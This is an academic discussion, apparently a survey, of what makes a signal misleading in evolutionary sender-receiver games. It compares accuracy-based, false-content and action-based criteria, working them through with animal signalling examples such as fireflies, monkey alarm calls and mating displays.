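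The second shift is a new example, not one from the literature. A sender would produce it by using a signal every time in S3, about 3 per cent of the time in S1, and 1.7 per cent of the time in S2. When the true state is S1, the signal is in effect a false alarm for S3. It raises the probability of S3 from 1 to 31 per cent and slightly lowers the probability of S1. The signal still improves the receiver's probabilities by the Brier and spherical measures, because it also cuts the probability of S2, the false state that was initially the most probable, almost in half.

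In the third shift, which is Park's, only the spherical measure worsens. The signal raises the probabilities of S1 and S2 by 0.05 each, but this is a proportionally larger gain for S2, the false state.

### Can ruling out a falsehood make someone less accurate?

The dispute over the first shift is the most developed, because the Brier measure is the most popular of the three. Joyce and Pettigrew, two leading advocates of grounding epistemology in accuracy, have defended it. Fallis and Lewis criticized it in 2016 and developed their criticism in later work. Their central principle, Elimination, is that probabilities become more accurate when evidence reduces the probability of a false hypothesis to zero and leaves the ratios among the others unchanged.

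They support it with cases of inquiry. For example, a detective has ten suspects and at first considers the murderer a third as likely to be guilty as each of the nine innocent suspects. As the detective clears the innocent suspects one by one, the Brier score gets worse, rising from 1.03 to 1.125 when only one innocent suspect remains. It drops to zero when the detective clears that suspect too. If all ten suspects had started out equally likely, every clearance would have improved the score.

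Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue that the history of science is full of such cases. In 1887, the celebrated Michelson-Morley experiment counted against the theory that the Earth moves through a stationary ether, the supposed medium of light. It did not decide between the theory that the Earth drags the ether along and the true theory that there is no ether. Lewis and colleagues suppose that a well-informed scientist of the time gave the true theory a probability of 0.04 and each ether theory 0.48. Ruling out the stationary ether raises the scientist's Brier score from 1.38 to 1.69, which means the scientist becomes less accurate by this measure.

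Lewis and colleagues also describe a milder case, about the causes of autism, which avoids the objection that a scientist who ends up over 90 per cent confident in a falsehood has hardly made progress. A scientist in 1999 gives 0.45 to the truth, that there are environmental causes but the MMR vaccine is not one of them, 0.5 to there being no environmental causes, and 0.05 to the vaccine being a cause. When studies rule out the vaccine, the probabilities become (0.47, 0.53, 0) and the Brier score still worsens, from 0.555 to 0.562. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the precise starting probabilities in these historical cases are guesses, but they show that the Brier score worsens for a large, continuous range of them.

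Anyone who updates on such evidence still lowers their expected inaccuracy, and nobody can do better without knowing the truth. This is a common defence of the Brier measure, but it doesn't show whether the person's actual inaccuracy went down, as Lewis and Fallis and their critic Dunn all point out. Actual inaccuracy is what counts for signals, because the question is whether this signal, sent in this state, moved the receiver away from the truth.

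Joyce suggested to Lewis and Fallis another defence, that a person's prior probabilities "aim" the shift that evidence produces, so good evidence can move someone with badly inaccurate priors away from the truth. Lewis and Fallis reply that the evidence does not favour any surviving hypothesis over another, so it is hard to see how it could mislead. In a signalling game, however, this reply assumes what is in dispute, because a signal can favour neither S1 nor S2 and still leave the receiver much more confident of S2 if S2 was already more probable.

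Dunn defends the Brier verdict more directly. Dunn holds that accuracy involves two ideals: giving more probability to truths and giving less to falsehoods. Someone who spreads their confidence over several false hypotheses meets the second ideal better than someone who puts the same confidence in just one. Eliminating a false hypothesis can therefore reduce accuracy, because the harm from concentrating probability on another false hypothesis can exceed the benefit from raising the probability of the true one. Knab and Schoenfield hold instead that only the total probability of the false hypotheses matters, not how it is distributed.

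Lewis and Fallis grant that the distribution of probability over the false hypotheses matters. If the true hypothesis stays at 1/7, while the 6/7 that two false hypotheses shared equally all goes to one of them, they say the change is clearly for the worse, because nothing makes up for the concentration. But in the shift to (1/4, 3/4, 0) the true hypothesis also gains probability, and they think the Brier measure gives this gain too little weight. The two sides therefore disagree about how much the truth's probability must rise to make up for a less even spread over falsehoods.

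Park argues that Lewis and Fallis measure this rate as a ratio without justifying that choice. In their example, the probabilities of the true hypothesis and the surviving false one both grow by a factor of 1.75, so by ratio the evidence is neutral between them. Measured by difference, the true hypothesis gains only 0.11 and the false one 0.32. Park proves that if evidence adds at least as much to the probability of the true hypothesis as to that of any other, the Brier and logarithmic scores never worsen, though the spherical score can. To support using differences, Park describes a card drawn from a deck and a lottery ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning. The true hypothesis is that the card is a heart and the ticket wins. Learning that the card is not black doubles the probability of this hypothesis from 1/400 to 1/200, but it also doubles that of a heart with a losing ticket,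 from 99/400 to 99/200, and that of a diamond, from 1/4 to 1/2. Park doubts that such a tiny gain for the true hypothesis makes the person more accurate overall.

Differences fit badly with Bayes's rule, however, which works by ratios. If a sender always sends a signal in both S1 and S2, the probabilities of both states rise by the same ratio, so the state with the higher prior rises by more. Measuring by difference would therefore count the signal as favouring S2 over S1 merely because S2 was more common, although the sender uses the signal the same way in both.

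There are also more abstract arguments for the Brier measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions, both published in 2010, that single it out, and another set that admits a wider class of strictly proper measures. Pettigrew later argued from symmetry. We think of inaccuracy as a distance between a person's probabilities and the truth, but we have no intuition about which to measure from. Pettigrew reasons that we would have one if the direction made a difference, so the right distance must be the same both ways. Among the candidates, only the Brier measure comes from a symmetric distance.

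The way Godfrey-Smith arrives at the logarithmic measure depends on the direction in which distance is measured. The Kullback-Leibler distance from the posterior to the truth is infinite whenever any false state has a probability above zero, so it would be useless for comparing signals. Dunn answers Pettigrew that the absence of an intuition proves little. A set of probabilities and a set of truth values are also different kinds of thing, so there is no reason to expect the distance between them to be the same in both directions.

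### Neutrality between the measures

Fallis and Lewis say that their paper on deception does not depend on which measure is correct. That is true of their two verdicts about the three-state game: that M1 does not mislead in the pooling system, which is their objection to Skyrms, and that it does mislead in the mixing system, which is their own example of deception. But a criterion that covers signals in general needs a specific measure, and they admit that without an agreed one it is unclear how to state necessary and sufficient conditions for a misleading signal. The measures disagree even in the game that Fallis and Lewis use, where the priors are equal, and unequal priors make the problem worse.

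Elsewhere they argue that Elimination is true, and if it is, the Brier measure does not measure inaccuracy at all. Even without the Brier measure, the logarithmic and spherical measures disagree about M1 in the three-state game whenever x is between 0.586 and 0.667.

One could count a signal as misleading only if it worsens the score on all three measures. With equal priors, this rule would give the same verdicts as the logarithmic measure alone. With unequal priors, it would not count the false alarm for S3 as misleading, even though that signal lowers the true state's probability, and it would also exclude every other signal on which the measures disagree. Applying the rule would still require deciding which measures to include, and that is the matter in dispute.

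The case for simply adopting the logarithmic measure is stronger for signalling than for epistemology at large. Many epistemologists want a measure from which they can prove that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. The logarithmic measure can't do this in the form given here. Because it ignores false states, as Park explains, someone who gave every state a probability of 1 would get a perfect score. Another version adds a penalty for probability given to each false state, but it violates Elimination. Lewis and Fallis prove that the same is true of every continuous, strictly proper measure that adds up a separate score for each state and treats truth and falsity symmetrically. A sender-receiver game doesn't require such a proof, because the posteriors come from the priors and the sender's strategy by Bayes's rule and so always add up to 1.

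The Brier and spherical measures also share a difficulty with Skyrms's criterion, because their verdict depends on how finely one divides the states that did not occur. When x is 0.6 and an amphibious female sends M1, both scores worsen. But if the list of states contains only "amphibious" and "not amphibious", M1 moves the probabilities from (1/3, 2/3) to (0.4, 0.6), which is an improvement on every measure. The reverse happens with the false alarm for S3, which improves both scores if the list separates S2 from S3 but worsens them if the list has only "S1" and "not S1". The logarithmic score is the same with either list.

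Under the logarithmic measure, a signal that slightly raises the probability of the true state improves accuracy, however much it worsens the receiver's other probabilities. In an example of Dunn's, the propositions A, B and C answer three independent questions, and all are true. Someone gives A a probability of only 0.2, but B and C about 0.81 each. They then learn that A is true. Because of how they had distributed their probabilities over the combinations, B and C both drop to about 0.03. The probability that A, B and C are all true has risen from about 0.003 to 0.016, so the logarithmic score improves. But the person was wrong about one question and is now wrong about two, which Dunn calls a bad trade. Lewis and Fallis reply that the person has abandoned a mostly correct hypothesis for a mostly incorrect one, and that this is a loss of closeness to the truth, which is distinct from accuracy.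 Even so, a receiver who had relied on B and C could naturally complain that the signal had misled them.

Dunn's solution is to score each proposition separately and give more weight to those that interest the person or the scorer. The philosopher Levinstein connects measures with interests through decisions. The less accurate a person's probability for a proposition is, the more likely they are to choose wrongly when a decision depends on it. Under some natural assumptions, averaging the losses over the decisions they might face yields a strictly proper measure of the kind epistemologists accept. The choice of measure would then reflect which decisions a receiver is likely to face, so the same shift in probabilities could mislead one receiver and not another.

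## The false-content criterion: signals that say something untrue

Some philosophers think a signal misleads when its content, a claim about the state of the world, is false. This criterion requires no inaccuracy measure, and it fits the way biologists talk. They call an alarm false when there is no predator, and a display dishonest when a weak animal displays like a strong one. The criterion also makes the pooling system of the three-state game look simple. If M1 means "terrestrial or amphibious", it is true every time a female sends it, regardless of how it changes the probability of the other type.

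The false-content criterion is hard to apply because it is difficult to determine a signal's content. A signal in these games gets its meaning only from how senders and receivers use it, and that use includes the occasions on which it is supposedly false. For example, a monkey that gives an alarm call to scare others away from food is also using the call. If such uses help to determine what the call means, it is hard to see how the call could be false on those occasions.

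### Why Skyrms's contents are always true

Skyrms took a signal's propositional content to be the statement that the actual state is one of those the signal does not rule out. Under pooling, M1 rules out S3, so its content is "S1 or S2". A signal that rules out no state has no propositional content, however much it changes the states' probabilities.

Birch gives a short proof that such content can never be false. Suppose that a sender sends M in state Sx and that the content of M is false. The content must then exclude Sx, which requires P(Sx | M) = 0. Since Skyrms identifies probabilities with frequencies, this means that senders never send M in Sx, which contradicts the supposition that one did. The proof assumes nothing else about M or Sx, so it holds for every signal in every game.

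In the mixing system, M1 therefore means "terrestrial or amphibious" and is true even when an amphibious female sends it. A predatory firefly's flash is likewise true if it means "mate or predator". Stegmann (2018), in *The Content of Animal Signals*, objects that biologists don't attribute such disjunctive contents to signals. They take the flash to be about a mate in particular, and they classify some signals as false.

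Birch rejects relaxing the definition so that the content excludes any state whose posterior falls below, say, 1 per cent. His reasons go back to the philosopher Fred Dretske, on whose work Skyrms built. If a signal carries the information that B and the information that C, it should also carry the information that both are true. But a signal can make B and C each 99 per cent probable and their conjunction only 98 per cent probable. A 1 per cent threshold would also make little difference to the examples here, since M1 in the mixing system leaves S2 with a probability of 22 per cent.

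Another traditional repair identifies a signal's content with the information it has the biological function of carrying, so that false signals are malfunctions. Birch doubts that this suits animal communication, because a sender that profits from a false signal may be functioning perfectly. Signals in nature also hardly ever rule out a state completely, so natural selection can't have favoured them for doing so. Stegmann adds that predatory fireflies never send their flash when a receptive female of the prey species, which it is supposed to indicate, is present. The function of their flash is probably to mislead, in which case it does not represent a female at all.

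### Content at the nearest separating equilibrium

Birch proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry in better conditions. The philosopher Dennis Stampe suggested the general idea in 1977, when he argued that a representation's content depends on what would cause it under "fidelity conditions". These conditions have always been hard to specify. Birch identifies them with a separating equilibrium, in which senders use a different signal for each state, so that every signal identifies the state exactly. The content of M is the disjunction of the states that M would leave open at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual behaviour.

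If the population is already at a separating equilibrium, that equilibrium is the nearest. If the game has separating equilibria but the population has not reached one, the nearest is roughly the one that would take the smallest change in strategies. If the game has none, Birch looks for the smallest change to the game itself, such as to the cost of a signal, that would create one.

This makes falsehood possible. M may exclude Sx at the nearest separating equilibrium even though some senders in the actual population send M in Sx. Birch's proof against Skyrms no longer applies, because its two conditions now concern different populations.

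Birch's example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith named after an Elizabethan poet who, according to legend, gave his water to another soldier while mortally wounded himself. A sender is either needy or healthy, and a donor with water to give can't tell which. Signalling reduces the sender's payoff by c, and giving the water away reduces the donor's by d. The water adds a to a needy sender's payoff and b to a healthy one's, where a is greater than b. The two are relatives, so each counts the other's gains and losses at a fraction r of their value.

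Suppose the donor gives water only to senders who signal. Getting the water is then worth a − rd to a needy sender and b − rd to a healthy one. Needy senders will signal and healthy ones will stay silent only if the cost of signalling, c, lies between these two values. If c is less than b − rd, healthy senders would signal too, so this honest equilibrium does not exist. Birch cites a proof by Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman that a hybrid equilibrium can then exist. Needy senders always signal, healthy ones signal some of the time, and the donor gives water only to some of those who signal.

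For example, let r = 1/2, a = 0.8, b = 0.4, c = 0.1 and d = 0.3, and let one sender in four be needy. After subtracting half the donor's loss, a healthy sender gains 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 from the water, which is more than it loses by signalling. In the hybrid equilibrium, healthy senders signal a third of the time, and the donor responds to two signals in five. A healthy sender that signals then expects to gain 2/5 × 0.25 = 0.1 from the water, exactly what it loses by signalling. Half of the signals come from needy senders, so the average direct benefit of the water to those who signal is 0.6. The donor counts half of this, 0.3, which equals its own loss from giving.

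The signal raises the probability of need from 1/4 to 1/2 but rules out neither state, so it has no propositional content on Skyrms's account, though it does on Birch's. Raising the cost of signalling from 0.1 to 0.25, or lowering b from 0.4 to 0.25, would make the honest equilibrium possible. A reversed separating equilibrium, in which only healthy senders signal and the donor gives water to those who stay silent, would require lowering b to 0.05. Because the honest equilibrium is nearer, the signal means "needy" on Birch's account, and half of the signals are false. Birch notes that the reversed equilibrium generally requires implausible values, so the content is usually clear in this game.

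### Several nearest equilibria

In the separating equilibrium nearest to the three-state game's mixing system, terrestrial females send M1, amphibious females send M2 and aquatic females send M3. M1 therefore means "terrestrial" and is false when an amphibious female sends it. This signal is also misleading by the accuracy criterion.

The two criteria give different results when the females mix their signals more evenly. Suppose terrestrial females send M1 51 per cent of the time and amphibious females send it 49 per cent of the time. The nearest separating equilibrium is the same as before, so almost half of all M1 signals are false. Yet M1 moves the male's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.51, 0.49, 0), which is an improvement on every standard measure whichever type sent it. If both types send M1 exactly half the time, two separating equilibria are equally near and M1 has no determinate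 content. A tiny change in behaviour can therefore turn a signal with no determinate content into one that is false almost half the time.

The pooling system also has no clearly nearest separating equilibrium. It uses two signals for three states, so a separating equilibrium would require a third signal. Either terrestrial or amphibious females could adopt it, and the pooling system doesn't determine which. Birch describes a larger case with 100 states and 99 signals, in which 98 signals each identify one state and the last covers the remaining two. Birch concedes that it would be too strict to deny that such signals have any content just because no separating equilibrium is clearly the nearest.

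One could reply by treating the two states that share a signal as one, so that M1 under pooling means "terrestrial or amphibious", as one would expect. But this raises the question of when states may be merged. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. The call is then false if leopards and cheetahs are separate states, but true if "large cat" is a single state. A theorist could describe almost any signalling population as being at a separating equilibrium by merging enough states, or ensure that no population ever reaches one by dividing states finely enough.

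Birch calls this the partition problem. It affects any theory that derives content from information, and Birch offers no solution. One could count two states as the same if every act has the same payoffs in both. But payoffs in nature probably depend on so many small differences that few populations would then come close to a separating equilibrium.

Skyrms and Barrett give an example that is more damaging to Birch's account. The sender and receiver have identical interests, and there are three equally probable states, each with one correct act. The sender sends M1 in both S1 and S2. In S3 the sender sends M2 1 per cent of the time and M3 99 per cent of the time. The receiver responds to M1 with A1 99 per cent of the time and with A2 otherwise, and always responds to M2 and M3 with A3. This is an equilibrium, though not a separating one. The easiest way to make it separating is to transfer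 the rarely used M2 to S2, so on Birch's account M2 already means S2, even though the sender has only ever sent it in S3.

By the false-content criterion, M2 would then mislead every time, even though it makes the receiver certain of the true state and leads to the correct act. Skyrms and Barrett point out that the percentages needn't be so extreme. With 49 and 51 per cent, the nearest separating equilibrium is still the one that assigns M2 to S2.

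### Functional content

Shea and colleagues base a signal's content on what it does for the sender and receiver now, rather than on what it would indicate elsewhere. On their view, some uses of a signal benefit both parties and so keep the practice going. A vervet's snake call can mean "snake" even if most snake calls are false alarms, because the response persists due to the protection it gives when there is a snake.

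They turn this into a formula for a signal M in a system at equilibrium. The receiver must respond to M differently from at least one other signal. The calculation starts with the act that the receiver would choose without any signals. Each party's average payoff from this act, over all the states, is its baseline. For each act Aj and state Si, let g(Aj, Si) be the smaller of the two parties' surpluses over their baselines. The entry for Si is then

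xi = P(Si | M) × [P(A1 | M) × g(A1, Si) + P(A2 | M) × g(A2, Si) + …],

provided that both parties on average earn more than their baselines when the sender sends M in Si. Otherwise the entry is zero. Dividing each entry by the sum of all the entries gives a list that adds up to 1, the functional content of M. The numbers show how much each state contributes to keeping the signal in use. When some entries are zero, one can put the content into words as the disjunction of the other states.

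In the three-state game, the male would go to the water without a signal, which gives baseline payoffs of 6.7 for him and 4 for the female. After M1 in the pooling system, he goes to the beach and gets 8 while she gets 10, whether she is terrestrial or amphibious. His surplus of 1.3 is the smaller of the two, and both states have a posterior of 1/2. The functional content of M1 is therefore (1/2, 1/2, 0), or "terrestrial or amphibious", which is always true.

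The formula gives almost the same result for the mixing system. The surpluses are unchanged and the posteriors are 7/9 and 2/9, so the content is (7/9, 2/9, 0), which again means "terrestrial or amphibious". An amphibious female who sends M1 therefore says nothing false, but on Birch's account she does, and M1 makes the male's probabilities less accurate on every standard measure. Anyone who considers the mixing system a clear case of misleading signals has to reject either functional content or the false-content criterion.

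### The mating display

Shea and colleagues' main example of a false signal comes from a game in which males display to females. One in four males is high-quality. All males want to mate, but females want to mate only with high-quality males. Each cell lists the male's payoff first.

| | Female mates | Female refuses |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality male | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Low-quality male | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

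Males can give a display, M1, or do nothing, which counts as M2. Displaying lowers a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. At the equilibrium that Shea and colleagues describe, high-quality males always display and low-quality males display a third of the time. Females accept half of the males that display and none of the others.

The probability of high quality given the display is 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3), which is 1/2. A female who mates with a displaying male expects a payoff of (1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × 0) = 1, the same as if she refuses, so she has no reason to change how often she accepts. A low-quality male who displays expects 1.5 minus the 0.5 he loses by displaying, which is 1, the same as if he does nothing. A high-quality male gets 1.25 from displaying and 1 from doing nothing.

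Without signals, a female would average 0.5 from mating and 1 from refusing, so she would refuse, giving both sexes a baseline of 1. When a high-quality male displays, both earn more than this on average. When a low-quality male displays, the female gets 0 if she accepts and 1 if she refuses, an average of 0.5, which is below her baseline. The functional content of the display is therefore (1, 0), or "high quality", even though only half of the males that display are high-quality. The display is false when a low-quality male makes it. Doing nothing has no functional content, because a refusal leaves both parties at their baselines.

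Under Skyrms's definition, the display has no propositional content because it rules out neither kind of male. It does, however, have functional content. Shea and colleagues define deception as a false signal that leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. If the female refuses a low-quality male who displays, he has only attempted to deceive her.

However, this example doesn't distinguish the false-content criterion from the accuracy criterion. When a low-quality male displays, the female's probability for the true state falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Because there are only two states, her probabilities become less accurate on any measure. Fallis and Lewis note that the display also counts as deceptive on their view.

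### The baseline

Functional content can make a signal false even when nobody has any reason to deceive. Shea and colleagues discuss a common-interest game much like Skyrms and Barrett's. Both parties get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. The sender uses M1 in S1 and S2, and the receiver responds with A1 a fraction y of the time and with A2 otherwise. The baseline payoff is 1/3. After M1, the average payoff is y in S1 and 1 − y in S2. If y is at least 2/3, only S1 exceeds the baseline, so M1 means "S1" and is false whenever the sender sends it in S2. But the sender treats the two states alike, and the posterior probability of each after M1 is 1/2. By Shea and colleagues' own definition, this game has false content, as does the bottleneck game, in which interests are also identical, although they call the later mating display the first of their cases with false content.

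Alarm calls present a more basic problem. Suppose that there is a snake nearby one day in ten, and that all the monkeys in a group have the same payoffs. Without a snake, they get 10 if they keep feeding and 8 if they climb a tree. With a snake, they get 0 if they keep feeding and 6 if they climb. If there were no calls, they would keep feeding and average 9. An honest snake call makes them climb when there is a snake, which gets them 6 instead of 0. But 6 is still below the baseline of 9, so the call has no functional content, and a false alarm would not count as false. The formula fails here because it compares the payoff in a bad state with an average that comes mostly from good ones.

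An obvious repair compares the payoff in each state with what the parties would have got in that state without a signal. The snake call then means "snake", because 6 is more than 0, and the mating display still means "high quality". But whether a pooled signal is true depends on the baseline. In the pooling system, the male would go to the water without a signal and get 10 if the female is amphibious. After M1 he goes to the beach and gets 8. He gains from M1 only when the female is terrestrial, so M1 would mean "terrestrial" and would be false when an amphibious female sends it.

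Shea and colleagues acknowledge related difficulties with some costly signalling games, including versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game. These games have separating equilibria in which both parties do worse than they would with no signalling. The signals identify every state perfectly but have no functional content. They suggest that one might define the baseline more locally, using nearby states of the system in which both parties do worse, but they leave the question open.

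### When the parties benefit in different states

A referee gave Shea and colleagues another case in which the definition fails. It has four equally probable states, two costless signals and five acts, two pairs of which have identical payoffs.

| | A1 | A2 or A3 | A4 or A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| S2 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| S3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |
| S4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |

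Without signals, the receiver does best with A1, so both baselines are 2. At this equilibrium, the sender uses M1 in S1 and S2 and M2 in S3 and S4. The receiver responds to M1 with A2 or A3 and to M2 with A4 or A5. Both parties now average 2.5, so both benefit from the signals. But after M1, only the sender gains in S1 and only the receiver in S2. No state gives both parties more than their baselines, so every entry in the formula is zero, and one can't divide by their sum.

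Shea and colleagues suggest recording a separate content for each party, so that M1 means S1 for the sender and S2 for the receiver. This describes the parties' interests well, but it is awkward for a criterion of misleading, because in either state M1 is true for one party and false for the other. If only the receiver's content matters, M1 misleads in S1, even though all it does is rule out S3 and S4.

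They also consider merging S1 and S2 into a single state, in which both parties benefit on average. The signal's content would then be "S1 or S2", which is always true. But they have no rule for when to merge states that avoids turning every case of partial pooling into perfect signalling. This is Birch's partition problem again, and here it determines whether the signal has any shared content.

### Content from common interests

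Skyrms and Barrett derive a signal's content from the part of a game in which the sender's and receiver's interests agree. They divide each situation into what the sender observes and the context of the interaction. The game restricted to contexts in which both want the same thing is a signalling game of the kind Lewis described. A signal's content is the information it carries at, or close to, an equilibrium of this smaller game.

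"Wolf" thus gets its meaning from people who want to warn each other about wolves, not from boys who cry wolf for fun, even if such boys gave most of the alarms. Similarly, "Louis Vuitton" does not get its meaning from vendors of plastic handbags, even if they use the name more than anyone else. Skyrms and Barrett think dictionary writers tacitly follow the same rule.

They apply this to predatory fireflies. When the sender is a female of the male's own species, both want to mate, and she flashes only if she is ready. The flash therefore means that the sender is a receptive female of that species, and it is false when a predator sends it. Functional content gives the same result. The sender benefits whether she is a receptive female or a hungry predator, but the male who responds benefits only if she is a receptive female.

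Skyrms and Barrett also simulated how lying could develop from honest signalling. Their model is based on capuchin monkeys that give false alarms to steal food. In the first stage, a sender and a receiver with common interests learn by drawing balls from urns to use one signal for "predator" and another for "no predator". In the second stage, the sender can also learn to send the predator signal when there is no predator and there is food to steal, which happens in a quarter of the rounds. The simulated senders typically learned to lie in those rounds and signal honestly in the rest, and the signals kept their meanings. When chances to lie were much more frequent, lying eventually undermined those meanings.

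The account covers fewer games than its rivals. Skyrms and Barrett accept that it does not apply when there is no suitable context of common interest. In the three-state game, interests agree only when the female is aquatic. Aquatic females never send M1 under pooling or mixing, so the account gives M1 no content in either system. In the mating display, interests agree only when the male is of high quality. Restricting the game to those males leaves only one state, so the display has nothing to distinguish.

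### Signals outside equilibrium

Fallis and Lewis give an example of deception outside equilibrium that uses the same three types of female but different payoffs.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (terrestrial) | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| S2 (amphibious) | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| S3 (aquatic) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Every female would like the male to know her type, but the females have only two signals. At first, terrestrial females send M1 and the others send M2, and the male responds to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A3. An amphibious female gets 2 from M2 but would get 5 from M1, so selection favours amphibious females that send M1. Once they send it 2/7 of the time, the posterior after M1 is (7/9, 2/9, 0), just as in the mixing system, so M1 misleads by the accuracy criterion when an amphibious female sends it. The population is not at equilibrium, because amphibious females would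 do better to send M1 even more often.

Shea and colleagues define functional content only at equilibrium, so M1 has none here and can't be false. *Altruistic Deception* (Birch 2019) criticizes their account of deception for this reason. If we apply the formula anyway, the baseline is 4.7 for both parties, M1 means "terrestrial" and M2 means "aquatic". But then an amphibious female says something false whichever signal she sends, even though M2 raises the probability that she is amphibious from 33 to 42 per cent.

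Birch's own account of content handles M1 better. If the females acquired a third signal, either the amphibious or the aquatic ones might adopt it, but either way only the terrestrial females would send M1. M1 therefore means "terrestrial", and it is false when an amphibious female sends it. Birch still does not want to define deception by false content. On Birch's view, deception is more widespread than false content, which animal signals have only in special circumstances, broadly when a population is close to a separating equilibrium but deviates slightly from it.

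### True signals that mislead

Even with a perfect account of content, the criterion would have a further problem, because a true signal can mislead. Mary misled John about Valentino with a true statement about his illness. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte 2023) gives a purer case, the double bluff. A speaker knows that a listener distrusts them. The speaker believes that a road is very dangerous and says so to make the listener conclude that it is safe. If the speaker is right about the road, the warning is true, but it leaves the listener further from the truth.

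Mary's statement was true but led John to a different conclusion, so one might say that what she implied was false. This reply is harder to make about the double bluff, because the listener doubts what the speaker said. A defender of the criterion could claim that "dangerous" has come to mean "safe" between these two people. That might be right if the speaker had regularly called safe roads dangerous and the listener had adapted. But a listener can distrust a stranger at their first meeting, before any such practice could change the word's meaning.

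Stegmann's account of content suits the first kind of case. On this account, a signal's content for a receiver is the condition that accompanied earlier signals when the receiver learned or evolved its response to them. Male fireflies evolved to approach a certain flash because it accompanied females of their own species, so for them the flash means such a female, whoever sends it. Likewise, if a listener has learned from experience that a speaker's warnings accompany safe roads, the warning means "safe" to that listener, and the double bluff is false after all. The account doesn't help with the distrusted stranger, and Stegmann acknowledges that it can be hard to say exactly which conditions a receiver's response depends on.

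Artiga and Paternotte instead look for the falsehood in the state that the signal produces in the receiver. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis still look for it in the signal, but they propose a new account of content designed to handle mimicry.

False content is also not sufficient to make a signal misleading. Skyrms and Barrett mention a vendor in a bazaar who says that a watch is a genuine Rolex. On their account, the words have the meaning they have among honest dealers and customers, so the claim is false if the watch is a fake. But a buyer who knows that such vendors say this about every watch learns nothing from it. The buyer still thinks the watch is a fake and offers the price of a fake.

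## The action criterion: signals that make the receiver act worse

The buyer in the bazaar hears a false claim about a watch but loses nothing, because they make the same offer they would have made without it. One explanation of why the vendor does not mislead this buyer is that a signal misleads only when it makes the receiver act worse. This action criterion requires no account of content or measure of inaccuracy, but it does require a baseline to compare the receiver's result with, and the choice of baseline affects which signals count as misleading.

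Let S be the true state and u(A, S) the receiver's payoff from act A in that state. Let A(M) be the act that the receiver chooses after signal M, and A0 the act that the receiver would choose without a signal. M could then make the receiver worse off by any of these comparisons:

- Full knowledge: u(A(M), S) is lower than the payoff from the best act in S.
- Uninformed act: u(A(M), S) is lower than u(A0, S), the payoff in the same state without a signal.
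- Average payoff: u(A(M), S) is lower than the average of A0's payoffs over all the states, weighted by the priors.

Skyrms's definition of deception requires that the sender benefit "at the expense of the receiver", and Fallis and Lewis explain that he measures this expense against the payoff the receiver would get with full knowledge. Shea and colleagues use the average payoff in their formula for functional content, and they cite it when they deny that the pooling system involves deception.

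### Three baselines compared

The table applies the baselines to signals from the three-state game, the snake-call example and the bottleneck game. In the bottleneck game, actions A1, A2 and A3 give both parties payoffs of 7, 0 and 2 respectively in state S1; 4, 6 and 0 in S2; and 0, 5 and 10 in S3. The comparisons are this report's own calculations from these payoffs.

| Signal and true state | Receiver's payoff | Full knowledge | Uninformed act, same state | Average without a signal |
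|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, M1 in S1 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Pooling, M1 in S2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Mixing, M2 in S2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Bottleneck, M1 in S2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Honest snake call | 6 | 6 | 0 | 9 |

When an amphibious female sends M1 in the pooling system, the male goes to the beach and gets 8. If he had known her type, or if she had sent nothing, he would have gone to the water and got 10. M1 leaves him 2 worse off by either baseline, even though it makes his probabilities more accurate on every strictly proper measure. He is still 1.3 better off than his average of 6.7 without signals.

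The full-knowledge baseline can't replace an account of misleading, because under it a signal can count as harmful due to ignorance that the signal did not cause. Suppose that every female sent the same signal. The male would learn nothing and go to the water, where he gets 0 with a terrestrial female instead of 10. By this baseline, the signal would have made him worse off by 10, even though it changed neither his probabilities nor his act. Skyrms avoids this result by applying the baseline only to signals that already carry misinformation.

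The average mixes the effect of the signal with the luck of the state, so a monkey that heeds an honest snake call counts as worse off. The opposite error occurs with M1 in S2. The male loses 2 by listening, but he counts as better off because he would otherwise have gone to the water, and meeting an amphibious female was good luck for him.

The uninformed act is the most natural baseline because it isolates the difference the signal made on that occasion. But with this baseline, a signal can count as misleading even when the sender has done its best to help. In a new example, the sender and receiver have the same payoffs, there are three equally probable states, and only two signals are available. A cautious act pays 6 in every state. A1 pays 10 in S1, 4 in S2 and 0 in S3. A3 pays 10 in S3 and 0 in the other two states.

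Without signals, the receiver acts cautiously and gets 6. The best code uses M1 for S1 and S2, and M2 for S3. The receiver responds to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A3, and averages 8. In S2, however, M1 leads to a payoff of 4, whereas the cautious act would have yielded 6. Sending M2 instead would have been worse, with a payoff of 0. By this baseline, M1 misleads whenever S2 occurs, even though both parties want the same thing and are using the best code available.

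A receiver who responds optimally can't lose on average from free information, so larger gains in other states make up for any losses in some. Under pooling, the male loses 2 with amphibious females and gains 8 with terrestrial ones, so his average rises from 6.7 to 8.7. But this average doesn't show whether the signal misled him about a particular female.

### When accuracy and payoff disagree

M2 in the mixing system is a clearer case than M1 under pooling, because M2 isn't misleading even by Skyrms's criterion. When an amphibious female sends M2, the true state becomes more probable and every false state becomes less probable. Yet the male responds by going to the beach, where he gets 8. Without a signal, he would have gone to the water and got 10.

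He was going to choose the water, which was right, but partly for the wrong reason. Water suits both amphibious and aquatic females, and half of its appeal came from the possibility that she was aquatic. M2 correctly rules that out. Water is then worth 7.8 to him and the beach 8, so he switches to the beach. It would be odd to say that M2 misled him, since he now has a much better idea of her type.

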